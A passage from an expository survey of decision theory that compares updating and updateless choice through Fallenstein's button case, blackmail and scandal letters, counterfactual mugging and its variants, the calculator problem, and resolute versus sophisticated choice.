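Three values of *p* then pass the causal test: 0, about 0.36 and about 0.88. Their prior expected utilities are 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19. The best plan again passes, and so does the worst.

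Cooper and colleagues prove that causal reasoning agrees with the best plan whenever a finite number of simulated acts could reproduce the other party's behaviour. They extend the result to any behaviour that varies smoothly with the agent's plan, even without actual simulations. But they show that if the behaviour can change abruptly with the plan, then in some cases no reasonable rule for location probabilities makes causal reasoning reliably agree with the best plan.

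A causal decision theorist might reject these results as a defence of taking one box. "Best beforehand" is meant here in an evidential sense, in which the agent's plan counts as evidence of the prediction. If the predictor had based his forecast on her DNA at birth, a causal decision theorist deciding at any later time would plan to take both boxes. She also needs a reason to think she might be a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything certain to act exactly as she does. That is plausible for a detailed simulation, but much less so for a forecast based on her DNA.

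### Calculating gains from the start

Tewolde and colleagues measure the gain from changing an act by its effect on the agent's prior expected utility. Suppose a game reaches some point with probability 0.01, and a different act there would yield 1 more unit of utility. The gain is 0.01 by their measure, which is calculated from the start of the game, although it would be 1 if calculated from that point.

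Tewolde and colleagues say that the first measure may suit people, who care about how their acts affect their present selves. They prefer the second for AI systems and teams, because these should aim for the best overall result even if they can change only their present act. Their examples include a driving assistant that is not allowed to store information about the driver, and an AI system that must act in the real world without knowing how it acted in simulated tests. Ann and her companions are also a team, since they share one goal and cannot communicate after the donor tosses the coin.

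At any point the plan can reach, the gain calculated from the start and the gain calculated from the point itself differ by a constant factor, so both rank the acts there in the same order. But the choice between them can affect which mistakes a program tolerates. A program that stops searching when no change would gain more than 0.05 may ignore a mistake if it calculates gains from the start, but correct it if it calculates them from the point itself. Calculating from the start is also simpler for a point the plan never reaches, because the gain is zero. Calculating from the point itself would require a belief about where the agent would be if something impossible happened.

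In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass want strategies to remain optimal even at points the game would not normally reach. In their account, players commit to these strategies before the game starts.

### Bargaining without counting the rounds

In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, Wittbrodt (2026) studies what happens when an absent-minded agent faces an opponent. A buyer and a seller have a fixed number of rounds in which to agree on one of two contracts. The seller prefers the first contract and the buyer the second, and both get nothing if they run out of rounds. In each round, the seller offers one of the contracts, and the buyer accepts or refuses without knowing which round it is. This doesn't require a bad memory, since the buyer could be a committee whose mandate lists acceptable offers without mentioning how many rounds remain.

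Wittbrodt shows that the buyer behaves in equilibrium like someone who chooses one rule before the negotiation and applies it throughout. Suppose there are two rounds and neither side loses anything by delay. Each side values its preferred contract at 2 and the other contract at 1. In one equilibrium, the seller offers her preferred contract in the first round and tosses a fair coin to choose which contract to offer in the second. The buyer always accepts his preferred contract and accepts hers half the time.

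When the buyer hears her preferred offer, frequency weighting makes him 80% confident that it is the first round. Accepting is worth 1. Refusing is worth 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 as well, because he can expect 1.25 from a second round and nothing after that. He is therefore willing to accept half the time. Now suppose he chooses his probability *p* of accepting her preferred contract before the negotiation, taking her strategy as given. His expected utility is

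p + (1 − p)(1 + p/2) = 1 + p/2 − p²/2

which is highest at *p* = 1/2, where it is 1.125. Unlike the deciders' expected donation, it has only one peak, so the calculation during the negotiation can't support a worse rule against this seller.

A buyer who could count the rounds would get a utility of only 1. He would accept anything in the second round, so the seller would never need to offer him his preferred contract. Because he can't count, he can credibly refuse a final offer, so she sometimes gives way. The seller's expected utility falls from 2 to 1.5, and one negotiation in eight ends without a contract.

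## Choices that affect whether the information arrives

A buyer who accepts the first offer never hears a second one, so how he answers affects what he learns. A predictor can tie an agent's information to her choices more closely, by telling her something only if he expects her to respond in a certain way. Her information is then no longer act-independent, and the plan that comes out best in a posterior calculation can be worse than an alternative in every respect she cares about.

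### The button

Benja Fallenstein, who has worked on decision theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example. A predictor puts a woman to sleep for most of a century. When she wakes, he hands her a box with a button and explains that one of two things has happened. Either humanity has flourished and he predicted that she would press the button, or humanity has died out and he predicted that she wouldn't. Otherwise he would have woken her without giving her the button. Pressing it only costs her a small payment. (Fallenstein originally attached a horrific penalty to pressing, but later agreed with a reader that $1 would have served just as well.)

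Suppose a saved world is worth 1,000 to her, a lost world is worth 0, and the payment costs her 1. Beforehand she thinks the two worlds equally likely, and the predictor is right 99% of the time in either world, whatever she plans to do.

| World and prediction | Probability | If she plans to press | If she plans not to press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved, correct | 0.495 | Button, 999 | No button, 1,000 |
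| Saved, mistaken | 0.005 | No button, 1,000 | Button, 1,000 |
| Lost, correct | 0.495 | No button, 0 | Button, 0 |
| Lost, mistaken | 0.005 | Button, −1 | No button, 0 |

Planning not to press is at least as good in every row. Yet once she has the button, she may value each plan by the probabilities she would have if she were following it. For pressing, this gives

(0.495 × 999 − 0.005 × 1) / 0.5 = 989

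and for not pressing

(0.005 × 1,000 + 0.495 × 0) / 0.5 = 10

so pressing seems far better. The prior expected utilities are 499.5 for pressing and 500 for not pressing. The difference is the payment of 1 multiplied by the 0.5 probability that she gets the button and has to pay.

The problem arises here because the two plans put the button in different states. No row of the table contains the button under both plans, so 989 and 10 are averages over entirely different possibilities. The absent-minded driver got 0.53 instead of 2/3 for a different reason. He divided by a number that depended on his plan, whereas the woman receives the button with probability 0.5 on either plan.

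| | Contribution with the button | Contribution without it | Prior expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to press | 494.5 | 5 | 499.5 |
| Plan not to press | 5 | 495 | 500 |

Pressing gains 489.5 in the cases where she has the button and loses 490 in the cases where she doesn't.

She might defend pressing by pointing to other people's experience. If 1,000 people who plan to press go through the experiment separately, about 500 of them get a button, and 495 of those live in saved worlds. Of 1,000 people who plan not to press, 500 also get a button, but only 5 of those live in saved worlds. However, counting people without buttons, about 500 people in each group live in saved worlds. People with buttons who press do better than those who don't because the predictor chose who got buttons differently in the two groups.

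### Three rules for plan-dependent information

Fallenstein compares three rules for such cases. Write m(π, s) for a number that is 1 if an agent with plan π receives the information in state *s*, and 0 if she doesn't. *Naive updating* chooses the plan with the highest value of

Σₛ P(s) · m(π, s) · u(π, s) / Σₛ P(s) · m(π, s)

which is the plan's posterior expected utility when the evidence depends on the plan. This is the rule that gave 989 and 10.

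The next rule reinterprets updating as a kind of indifference. An agent who receives some information stops caring what happens in the other possibilities, though she doesn't treat them as ruled out. She gives each of them a utility of zero and keeps her prior probabilities, so she maximises only the numerator of the fraction, Σₛ P(s) · m(π, s) · u(π, s). The last rule is updateless choice, which maximises Σₛ P(s) · u(π, s).

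| Rule | Press | Don't press |
|---|---|---|
| Naive updating | 989 | 10 |
| Indifference to possibilities without the button | 494.5 | 5 |
| Updateless choice | 499.5 | 500 |

When the chance of receiving the information is the same on every plan, the first two rules always agree, because one rule's figures are the other's divided by a constant. The indifferent woman therefore presses too, though she doesn't think that pressing saves anyone. Planning to press makes it likely that she has the button in a saved world and lacks it in a lost one, and she doesn't care about a lost world in which she has no button.

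A milder version of this attitude, in which the agent discounts possibilities without the button instead of ignoring them, has the same problem unless the discount is very slight. If she multiplies their utilities by a weight *w*, pressing is worth 494.5 + 5*w* and not pressing is worth 5 + 495*w*, so she will still press unless *w* is at least about 0.999. The threshold is this high because the payment is tiny compared with the value of a saved world.

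### The utility of not being there

Adding a constant to every utility never changes which option is best under naive updating or updateless choice, but it can under the indifference rule. That rule counts the constant only in states where the agent receives the information, and all other states stay at zero. In the original button case, the ranking doesn't change, because the agent gets the button half the time under either plan and both values rise by the same amount. Suppose instead that the world has only a 0.2 probability of being saved. A woman who plans to press gets the button with probability 0.206, and one who plans not to press gets it with probability 0.794. Under the indifference rule, pressing has a value of about 198 and not pressing has a value of 2. If we add 1,000 to every utility, the values become about 404 and 796, so under this rule she should no longer press.

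Fallenstein makes the same point with an agent whose choice determines whether she exists. A predictor creates her only if he expects her to press a button. Suppose he is right 99% of the time, the world has utility 5 with or without her, and pressing lowers it by 1. The indifference rule gives 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 for pressing and 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 for not pressing, so under that rule she should press. If we subtract 10 from every utility, the values become −5.94 and −0.05, and she shouldn't. Naive updating gives the right answer on both scales, which is not to press, because given that she exists, pressing lowers utility by 1.

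Under the indifference rule, zero utility is the value of a world in which the agent doesn't exist, so someone has to decide whether such a world is better or worse than one in which she does. Ordinary conditioning doesn't require this judgement. An agent who conditions on a favourable report about her asset doesn't have to say how good it would have been never to read one.

The rule could express what an agent really wants. Fallenstein accepts that such an agent should press, but points out that she could then put her preferences into her utility function and choose updatelessly. Her preferences would also be very strange, because she would have to be indifferent to the fate of a person who had her whole history up to five seconds ago but didn't then receive a button. If the rule is meant only as a mathematical way of representing updating, it is hard to explain where the utility for not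 existing comes from.

Fallenstein also mentions the possibility of excluding a state only if the information would fail to arrive there on every available plan. Each row of the first table contains the button on one plan or the other, so this rule would exclude nothing, and the woman would correctly refuse to press. Fallenstein considers the rule ad hoc because the states the woman may exclude would depend on her list of options. Adding an option she would never choose could bring a state back into the calculation.

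### Must someone who takes one box press the button?

Someone might object that anyone who takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem should also press. In both cases, a reliable predictor has already acted, and a small sacrifice is strong evidence of something much more valuable. It seems inconsistent to give up $1,000 as evidence that the million is there but refuse to give up 1 as evidence that humanity has survived.

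We can reply by asking what the agent would commit herself to before the predictor makes his prediction. Committing to take one box makes the predictor likely to fill it, which is worth far more than the $1,000 she gives up. Committing to press the button has no such benefit, because it leaves humanity's chances at 0.5 and affects only which worlds contain the button and whether she pays.

The reply works for people who take one box because it is the best prior plan, or for a related reason. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) defends one such view. On this theory, an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure, which the predictor has also worked out. A different output would have changed his prediction but not whether humanity survived, so she takes one box and doesn't press the button. Isaacs and Levinstein mention another view, Christopher Meacham's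 cohesive decision theory, on which an agent should, roughly, do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the start of her life. They conclude that taking one box need not mean paying for good news.

But an evidential decision theorist who updates can't use this reply. She takes one box because doing so would be good news, and when she has the button, pressing it would be good news too. So the objection succeeds against her, and if pressing is clearly wrong, that counts against her reason for taking one box.

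### Paying for a reassuring message

The same reasoning can be much more expensive. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an artificial agent that trades on the stock market and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts perfectly whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a message asking for it. He sends the message only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and it wouldn't. The message explains all this.

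Once the agent has the message, there is no scandal if it pays, and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. An evidential decision theorist therefore recommends paying.

| | Chance of receiving the message | Expected loss beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | 99.6% | $100.2 million |
| Refuse if asked | 0.4% | $0.6 million |

Paying can't prevent a scandal, and an agent known to pay will almost always receive the message.

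*Functional Decision Theory* discusses a version with termites, in which a house owner receives a similar letter. Once the letter has arrived, refusing to pay would be conclusive evidence of termites, even if the owner knows that she is inclined to pay. Evidential decision theorists therefore can't rely on their common defence that an agent who knows her own inclinations well learns nothing further from her act. The only exception is an owner who is already certain that she won't pay, because she can't condition on paying.

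### Whether updating is to blame

Fallenstein knew of no better way to update in such cases than naive updating, the indifference rule or the ad hoc alternative, and provisionally concluded that we should give up updating and choose updatelessly. The button case alone doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because the woman can update on receiving the button and then use the same probabilities to value both acts, as a causal decision theorist would. She is 99% confident that the world is saved if she expects to press, and 1% confident if she expects not to.

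| | Press | Don't press |
|---|---|---|
| She expects to press | 989 | 990 |
| She expects not to press | 9 | 10 |

Whatever she expects, not pressing is better by 1. Naive updating gives the wrong answer because it compares the 989 in the top row with the 10 in the bottom row. It assigns different probabilities to the state of the world depending on which act she is considering, although the act can't affect that state. A causal decision theorist who updates refuses to pay for the message about the scandal for the same reason.

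The woman does not need an exact prior to reach this answer either. Not pressing is at least as good as pressing in each of the four states, so it would remain the best plan even if the world were almost certainly saved or the predictor were much less reliable.

Fallenstein's conclusion has more support in cases where refusing does cause harm once the information has arrived. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a blackmailer with a secret whose publication would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each. She has a program that publishes the secret unless the victim sends her $1,000, and she can't stop it once she has started it. Since publication would hurt her too, she starts it only if she predicts that he will pay. The program then sends him a letter.

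A victim who has the letter loses $1,000 if he pays and $1,000,000 if he refuses. Using fixed probabilities doesn't give him a reason to refuse, because refusing would cause the secret to come out. Causal and evidential decision theorists who update would both tell him to pay. But suppose the blackmailer correctly identifies everyone who would pay and mistakes 0.09% of those who would refuse for people who would pay. A plan to pay loses $1,000 for certain, while a plan to refuse loses $1,000,000 with probability 0.0009, or $900 on average. An updateless chooser therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter.

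It doesn't tell him to refuse every threat. If the error rate rises above 0.1%, the plan to pay has the smaller expected loss. (*Functional Decision Theory* gives 0.011% as a rate at which the victim should pay, but this must be a slip for 0.11%, since an error rate of 0.011% would make refusing cost only $110 on average.)

The argument for refusing is that the victim would have committed to refusing if he could, and that an action worth committing to is also worth taking without a commitment. *Functional Decision Theory* adds that an agent who predictably acts this way gets the benefits of a commitment without arranging one. One objection is that a commitment is useful because it comes before the blackmailer's prediction, and that refusing can no longer prevent the letter once it has arrived. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that the rational choice can change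 over time in this way. Counterfactual mugging raises the same dispute.

Even someone who accepts the argument for refusing has reason to keep updating her beliefs. Suppose the woman with the button has decided not to press it, and someone offers her a ticket for 60 that pays 100 if humanity has died out. The predictor ignored this offer when he decided whether to give her the button. Conditioning on having the button makes her 99% confident that the ticket will pay, so she buys it. She would also buy it under updateless choice, because the plan to buy the ticket if she receives the button has an expected gain, before she updates, of 0.495 × 40 − 0.005 × 60 = 19.5. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* treats rules for updating on observations as rules about how likely different worlds are. If that is right, she can consistently be 99% confident that humanity has died out and still refuse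 to press.

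## Payoffs in possibilities the agent has ruled out

The woman who held the button could condition on having it and still choose well, because pressing it couldn't have saved anyone. Conditioning can harm an agent more when her plan brings a real benefit that occurs only in a possibility she now knows to be false. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) gives the standard example.

An honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, he asks the agent for $100. After heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid after tails. She first hears about the arrangement when the coin has landed tails and he is asking for the money. He will never come back, and nothing else depends on her answer. (One reader of the post pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar idea of Josh von Korff's in 2007.)

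If we treat dollars as utilities, the two plans make these contributions beforehand.

| | Heads | Tails | Prior expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to pay | 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 | 0.5 × −100 = −50 | 4,950 |
| Plan to refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once she knows the coin landed tails, paying is worth −100 and refusing is worth 0. She has conditioned correctly, since her information doesn't depend on her plan. The predictor would have asked her for money after tails whatever she planned to do. But what she would do after tails also determines what she would have received after heads. The −100 leaves out that payoff, which makes up nearly all of the plan's value, so the case fails the condition that excludes outside effects.

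According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, she should refuse under causal and evidential decision theory but pay under updateless decision theory. Unlike one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, paying isn't good news to an evidential decision theorist, because she already knows that she won't get the $10,000. The page also mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that she should pay if the predictor keeps returning, since paying makes a reward more likely next time. Paying would then be an ordinary investment, which Nesov rules out by making the offer unique.

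### Commitments she had no chance to make

If the agent had known about the offer before the toss, she would have wanted to bind herself to pay. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which she loses $1,000 if she refuses. After tails, she would prefer paying $100 to losing $1,000, and the predictor would know this. She should have been willing to give almost $4,950 for such a contract. Someone who thinks she should pay will say, as with the blackmailer's victim, that if an act is worth binding oneself to, it is also worth doing without a contract.

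A reader of Nesov's post argues for paying by considering what sort of person she should want to be. If the coin had landed heads and the predictor had told her that she would have received $10,000 had she been someone who pays after tails, she would certainly wish she were such a person. Before the toss, heads and tails are equally likely, so she should want to be that sort of person, and that sort of person pays when the predictor asks.

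One can reply that after tails she wishes instead to be someone who refuses. In Newcomb's problem, anyone who acts as if she had committed to taking one box will find the million in it, whereas after tails, anyone who acts as if she had made no commitment keeps her $100. According to a LessWrong page, Nesov himself saw this difficulty. Yudkowsky's slogan that rationalists should win might be a reason to refuse.

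Another reader of the post offers a more familiar case. A company is selling the last two $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, one of which must win. You aren't there, so your friend Bob buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and he asks you for $100. Most of us would probably pay, and the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But we might pay for the sake of the friendship, or to encourage Bob to do the same again. Bob also lost money trying to help you, whereas the predictor has spent nothing. And Bob might have handed over the prize even to someone who would never have repaid him.

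Refusing leaves an agent worse off on average only if she can't bind herself, and one might defend the theory that tells her to refuse on that ground. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne used this defence in 2004 for other cases, in which standard decision theory leads agents who can't bind themselves to make a series of choices that ends in disaster. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues that the defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and that we should reject it.

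If he is right, the loss of 4,950 counts against refusing, but we still need a theory that recommends paying. Schwarz describes a family of theories, including Meacham's cohesive theory and functional decision theory, that develop the idea of choosing the acts that agents who do well are disposed to choose. In counterfactual mugging, "doing well" is ambiguous, because people disposed to pay do better than people disposed to refuse on average over many tosses, but worse whenever the coin lands tails.

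### Changing oneself in advance

Suppose the agent can choose today to become someone who will pay if a predictor's coin lands tails tomorrow. An expected-utility maximiser should do so. Decision theorists call a theory *reflectively consistent* if an agent who follows it would not choose to replace it with another. A theory that tells her to refuse to pay after tails fails this test. A commenter on Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* concludes that agents should be fully updateless, and that there is little point in studying reflectively inconsistent theories because an AI system wouldn't keep one for long.

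This argument works only for tosses whose results she doesn't yet know. Suppose she can change herself tonight and faces two predictors. One will toss his coin tomorrow. The other tossed his yesterday, and she knows it landed tails. Becoming someone who pays the first predictor raises her expected utility by 4,950, while becoming someone who pays the second lowers it by 100. She would therefore become someone who pays the first and refuses the second. She would then be updateless about everything she learns after tonight, but not about what she already knows.

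Nesov's agent is in the same position as someone facing the second predictor. A defender of paying can answer that the agent should decide which rule she wants for all such cases and then apply it to this one. If she has ever thought about counterfactual mugging, she may in effect have chosen a rule already. But someone who first meets the problem after the coin has landed tails has no such rule, and she can reasonably say that this case differs from future ones because she knows how the coin landed.

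### Paying whichever way the coin lands

In a variant called the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*, the predictor asks for $100 after either result. He then gives the agent $10,000 if he predicts that she would have paid after the other result.

| Plan | Result if heads | Result if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Pay only after heads | −100 | 10,000 |
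| Pay only after tails | 10,000 | −100 |

Suppose an agent considers only the branch she is in, and treats what she would have done in the other branch as fixed. She will refuse to pay after heads and after tails, so she gets nothing. If she had always paid, she would have gained $9,900 whichever way the coin landed. This seems to show that she can't ignore branches she has ruled out, even if she cares only about the one she is in.

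However, she could pay here and still refuse in the original case. Her decision after heads is evidence of what she would have decided after tails, and the predictor has based her reward on the latter. If she thinks the two decisions match with probability *r*, paying is worth 10,000*r* − 100 and refusing is worth 10,000(1 − *r*), so paying is better if *r* is above 0.505. An evidential decision theorist can therefore pay for the sake of money she will actually receive, whereas in the original case she knows that no money is coming.

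After tails, she still has reason to pay if she is more than 51% confident that her two decisions match, even if the charge is $200 after tails and $100 after heads, so that the decisions are no longer exactly alike. The variant is a good argument against looking at one branch in isolation, but it doesn't show that a gain in the other branch is itself a reason to pay.

Demski distinguishes *all-upside* cases, in which an agent who chooses as her earlier self would have wanted gets the benefit herself, from *mixed-upside* cases, such as counterfactual mugging, in which the benefit goes to other possible selves that she no longer believes in. One of his all-upside cases is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction. If she works it out and treats it as settled, she will take both boxes. The predictor will have expected this, so she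 gets only $1,000. If she ignores the calculation and takes one box, she gets $1 million.

A reader objected that the gains go to different possible selves in both kinds of case. An agent who takes one box prevents the empty-box situation from arising, so the self who would have faced it gains nothing. Demski accepted this and described the difference in terms of commitment. All-upside commitments replace some possibilities with definitely better ones, while mixed-upside commitments are gambles.

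The prior matters much more in mixed-upside cases than in all-upside ones. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, always paying beats always refusing by 9,900 whatever the probability of heads. In counterfactual mugging, if heads has probability *h*, a plan to pay is worth 10,000*h* − 100(1 − *h*), which is positive only if *h* is above 1/101. Demski suggests that the two kinds of case may need different methods, with strong guarantees for all-upside cases and weaker ones for the rest. Someone who refuses to pay after tails could use his distinction to explain why she would still take one box.

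### Which earlier standpoint?

If the agent should use her prior to decide whether to pay, we need to know which prior. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from. Nesov supposes that the coin is deterministic, so anyone who knew enough about the toss could have ruled out heads in advance. The 0.5 reflects the agent's ignorance before the toss, but she now knows how the coin landed.

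A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines a second predictor, No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first one. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and the original predictor otherwise. A plan to pay is worth 4,950(1 − *p*), and a plan to refuse is worth 10,000*p*, so she should plan to pay only if *p* is below about 0.33. (Another reader gives the threshold as 9/29, or 0.31, but this assumes a price of $1,000 instead of $100.)

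An updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega just because the original predictor has appeared, since by the same reasoning she would have to dismiss the heads branch. She can reply that, beforehand, she had no more reason to expect predictors who reward refusing than predictors who reward paying, so these possibilities roughly cancel. This reply is plausible, but it depends on a further judgement about her prior.

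The choice of prior is harder if the predictor uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Suppose he picks a number with about 100 digits. If it isn't prime, he asks for $100. If it is prime, he gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid if it weren't. The agent should plan to pay if the chance that the number is prime is above 1/101, or about 0.99%. Demski asks how many rules of thumb about primes an agent should use before choosing her plan, and the answer can change whether she plans to pay.

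| What she takes into account | Chance that the number is prime | Better plan |
|---|---|---|
| Its length | 0.43% | Refuse |
| Its length, and that it is odd | 0.87% | Refuse |
| Also that 3 doesn't divide it | 1.30% | Pay |
| A full test, which shows it isn't prime | 0% | Refuse |

With a coin, it seems natural to judge from the moment before the toss. There is no such moment for the number's primality, because the number was never going to be prime. Demski sees no clear line between using too much of what one knows and using too little.

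A commenter suggested using the predictor's ignorance instead of the agent's own. Demski replied that the agent might then have to give up $10 for the sake of $1 million in a possibility she had always thought incredibly unlikely, merely because the predictor had thought it likely. He later conceded that paying might make sense if the predictor chose statements by a fair process that was as likely to pick true ones as false ones.

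### Caring less about the other branch

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, considers a variant in which the predictor asks for $100 after tails and would have given only $101 after heads. A plan to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $101 − 0.5 × $100 = $0.50, so an updateless agent still pays. Many people who would pay in the original case would presumably refuse here.

He suggests that an agent might care about the other branch, but less than about her own. If she multiplies its payoffs by a weight *w*, then in the $101 variant she compares 101*w* with 100, and pays only if *w* is above about 0.99. With a reward of $10,000, she pays if *w* is above 0.01. Alternatively, her utility function might combine an updateless concern for other people with a concern for herself that changes as she learns. She might then pay in the $101 variant if the money is for famine relief, but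 refuse if she would spend it on herself.

Partial concern reduces the conflict with her earlier self but doesn't remove it. Suppose *w* is 0.5. Before the toss, she gives both branches full weight, so she would like to bind herself to pay for any reward above $100. After tails, she will pay only if the reward would have been above $200. She should therefore still want a contract whenever the reward is between $100 and $200.

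### The calculator

In counterfactual mugging, the agent knows what would have happened after heads and must decide how much that matters. Nesov invented another case in which she must decide whether what she learned in one branch is evidence about the other.

A candidate in a test has to say whether the value of a formula is odd or even. She thinks the two are equally likely, so she types the formula into a calculator that is right 99% of the time. It displays "even", and she becomes 99% confident that the answer is even. The predictor then asks her to consider the counterfactual in which the calculator displayed "odd" for the same formula. On her test sheet in that counterfactual, he will write whatever answer she tells him to. Should she tell him to write "even"?

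One argument for "even" is that the formula has the same value in every possible world. If the value is probably even in this world, it is probably even in the other one too, and the calculator there must have made a mistake. The opposing argument uses her probabilities from before she saw the display.

| | Calculator displays "even" | Calculator displays "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| The value is even | 0.495 | 0.005 |
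| The value is odd | 0.005 | 0.495 |

Her plan is right with probability 0.99 if both sheets follow their own displays, and with probability 0.5 if both say "even". Nesov therefore holds that she shouldn't use probabilities she has updated on "even" to decide what to write when the display shows "odd".

One critic replied that it depends on how the predictor decides where to appear. For example, 100 candidates might have the same formula and a calculator each, with 99 of the calculators being right. The predictor visits one candidate and offers to copy her answer onto all the other candidates' sheets.

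| What happens to the sheets | Average number correct |
|---|---|
| Each follows its own display | 99 |
| All copy a candidate whose display is "even" | 50 |
| All copy a candidate picked at random | 99 |

If he always visits someone whose display is "even", all 100 sheets are right when the value is even and wrong when it is odd. If he picks a candidate at random, there is a 99% chance that all are right and a 1% chance that all are wrong, which gives the same average as leaving the sheets alone but with more risk.

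A candidate can reach the same answers by conditioning if she takes the visit into account. Suppose she knows that the predictor visits only someone whose display is "even". If the value is even, her chance of seeing "even" and getting the visit is 0.99 × 1/99 = 0.01. If it is odd, the chance is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Because these chances are equal, the visit returns her confidence that the value is even to 50%. She would correct one sheet if the value is even and spoil 99 if it is odd, so her average loss would be 49, the difference between 99 and 50. If the visit is random, she stays 99% confident, and her expected gain is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0.

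In Nesov's version, the other sheet exists only in a counterfactual, and the right answer depends on how that counterfactual differs from what actually happened. As another commenter pointed out, the answer is "even" if we imagine changing only the display, and "odd" if we imagine correcting an error inside the calculator. Nesov doesn't specify which change he means, so the case is weaker evidence than it first appears for always using prior probabilities in other branches.

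### One decision and its utility function

A different objection is that updateless choice undermines the reasons for having an expected-utility function. We usually attribute such a function to an agent because her decisions fit together. An updateless agent makes only one decision, the choice of a plan, so she has no other decisions for it to fit with. Her separate acts may also look incoherent, as when she gives away $100 for nothing although she prefers more money to less.

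A commenter on Demski's post helps to answer this by pointing out that, in Savage's theory, an act is any function from states to consequences, so a plan counts as an act. If an agent's ranking of plans satisfies Savage's axioms, she ranks them by expected utility. Paying after tails is consistent with those axioms, including P2, because the plans to pay and to refuse also have different consequences after heads.

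The reply shows that a single decision can maximise expected utility, but not that it must. Savage's axioms apply to the agent's whole ranking of plans, including pairs she will never choose between. Some arguments for accepting such axioms appeal to the losses an incoherent agent would suffer over a series of choices, and these arguments have less force for an agent who chooses only once.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

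Philosophers and economists discussed whether agents should keep to their plans long before Nesov's post. *the entangled dimensions of decision theory 5* separates this question from what an agent should suppose when she considers an act and how she should value a gamble. The literature distinguishes three kinds of agent, which we can compare by supposing that the predictor explains his offer before the toss.

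A *naive* chooser adopts the plan that looks best without asking whether she will carry it out. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts her later choices and considers only plans she will carry out. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out without reconsidering. Suppose the naive and sophisticated choosers would refuse after tails.

| | Value she expects before the toss | What she does after tails | Value she actually averages |
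|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 4,950 | Refuses | 0 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | Refuses | 0 |
| Resolute | 4,950 | Pays | 4,950 |

The sophisticated chooser would buy a contract if she could, and she would then do as well as the resolute chooser, except for the contract's fee. The naive chooser sees no need for a contract because she assumes she will pay.

In Nesov's original case, the agent has made no plan before the predictor asks, so a resolute chooser could refuse without breaking a resolution. Updateless choice is more demanding, because it requires the agent to follow the plan she would have made if she had known about the offer.

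Spohn's *Strategic Rationality* uses a puzzle by Gregory Kavka to discuss resolute choice, an idea it credits to Edward McClennen. Someone will receive a large reward if at midnight she firmly intends to drink a toxin the next day, which would make her painfully ill for several hours but do no lasting harm. After midnight, she no longer has any reason to drink it. If she foresees this, it is hard to see how she can form the intention. A resolute chooser forms the intention, gets the reward and drinks the toxin. Unlike the agent who pays after tails, she has actually received the benefit of her plan.

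Spohn suggests two ways to make sense of her behaviour. We could treat intending and drinking as one long act, since his theory leaves open how long an act may take. He admits that this may look like a trick. Alternatively, she could see that her usual way of choosing will trap her, and change her utilities so that she prefers to drink. He expects critics to find this as miraculous as resolute choice.

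### Better and worse standpoints

Spohn's main proposal is that an agent should first ask whether her later standpoint will be superior to, inferior to, or incomparable with her present one. Learning something usually leads to a superior standpoint, while forgetting or getting drunk usually leads to an inferior one. A change of taste may lead to a standpoint that is neither better nor worse.

His example is a guest going to a dinner party in the country, where he expects to drink. He can drive or take a taxi, and if he drives there, he will have to choose again for the trip home.

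| Plan | Value when sober | Value at the end of the party |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi both ways | −40 | −40 |
| Drive there, taxi home | −30 | −30 |
| Drive both ways | −50 | −5 |

While he is sober, he thinks it best to drive there and take a taxi home. But he knows that if his car is there he will drive home, because by then he will no longer take the risks seriously. So he has to choose between a taxi both ways and driving both ways. He values the taxi at −40. He values driving at −50 while sober, but would value it at −5 later. If he trusted his later judgement, he would take the car, but he considers it inferior, so he orders a taxi.

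Spohn's guest, like a sophisticated chooser, predicts what his later self will do. But he evaluates those actions from the best standpoint he could have reached, the one he would have after all the favourable changes open to him and none of the unfavourable ones. If wine makes him both friendlier and more reckless, he should judge as someone who has become friendlier but no more reckless. Spohn holds that no gain in happiness, however large, can make up for an inferior standpoint. He also takes it as basic that some standpoints are superior to others, and he thinks judgements about which ones are superior are subjective.

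The proposal requires more comparison between utilities than sophisticated choice does. The guest can predict what he will do at the end of the party from his ranking at that time alone, but he needs utilities with a common zero and a common unit to average the values of several possible later standpoints. Spohn assumes that such comparisons are possible but doesn't defend the assumption.

Spohn doesn't discuss counterfactual mugging, but his proposal seems to favour refusing to pay, because the agent who has learned that the coin landed tails knows more than she did and has forgotten nothing. He mentions possible exceptions to the rule that information improves a standpoint, such as what one might learn from a friend's diary, but the result of a coin toss isn't like that.

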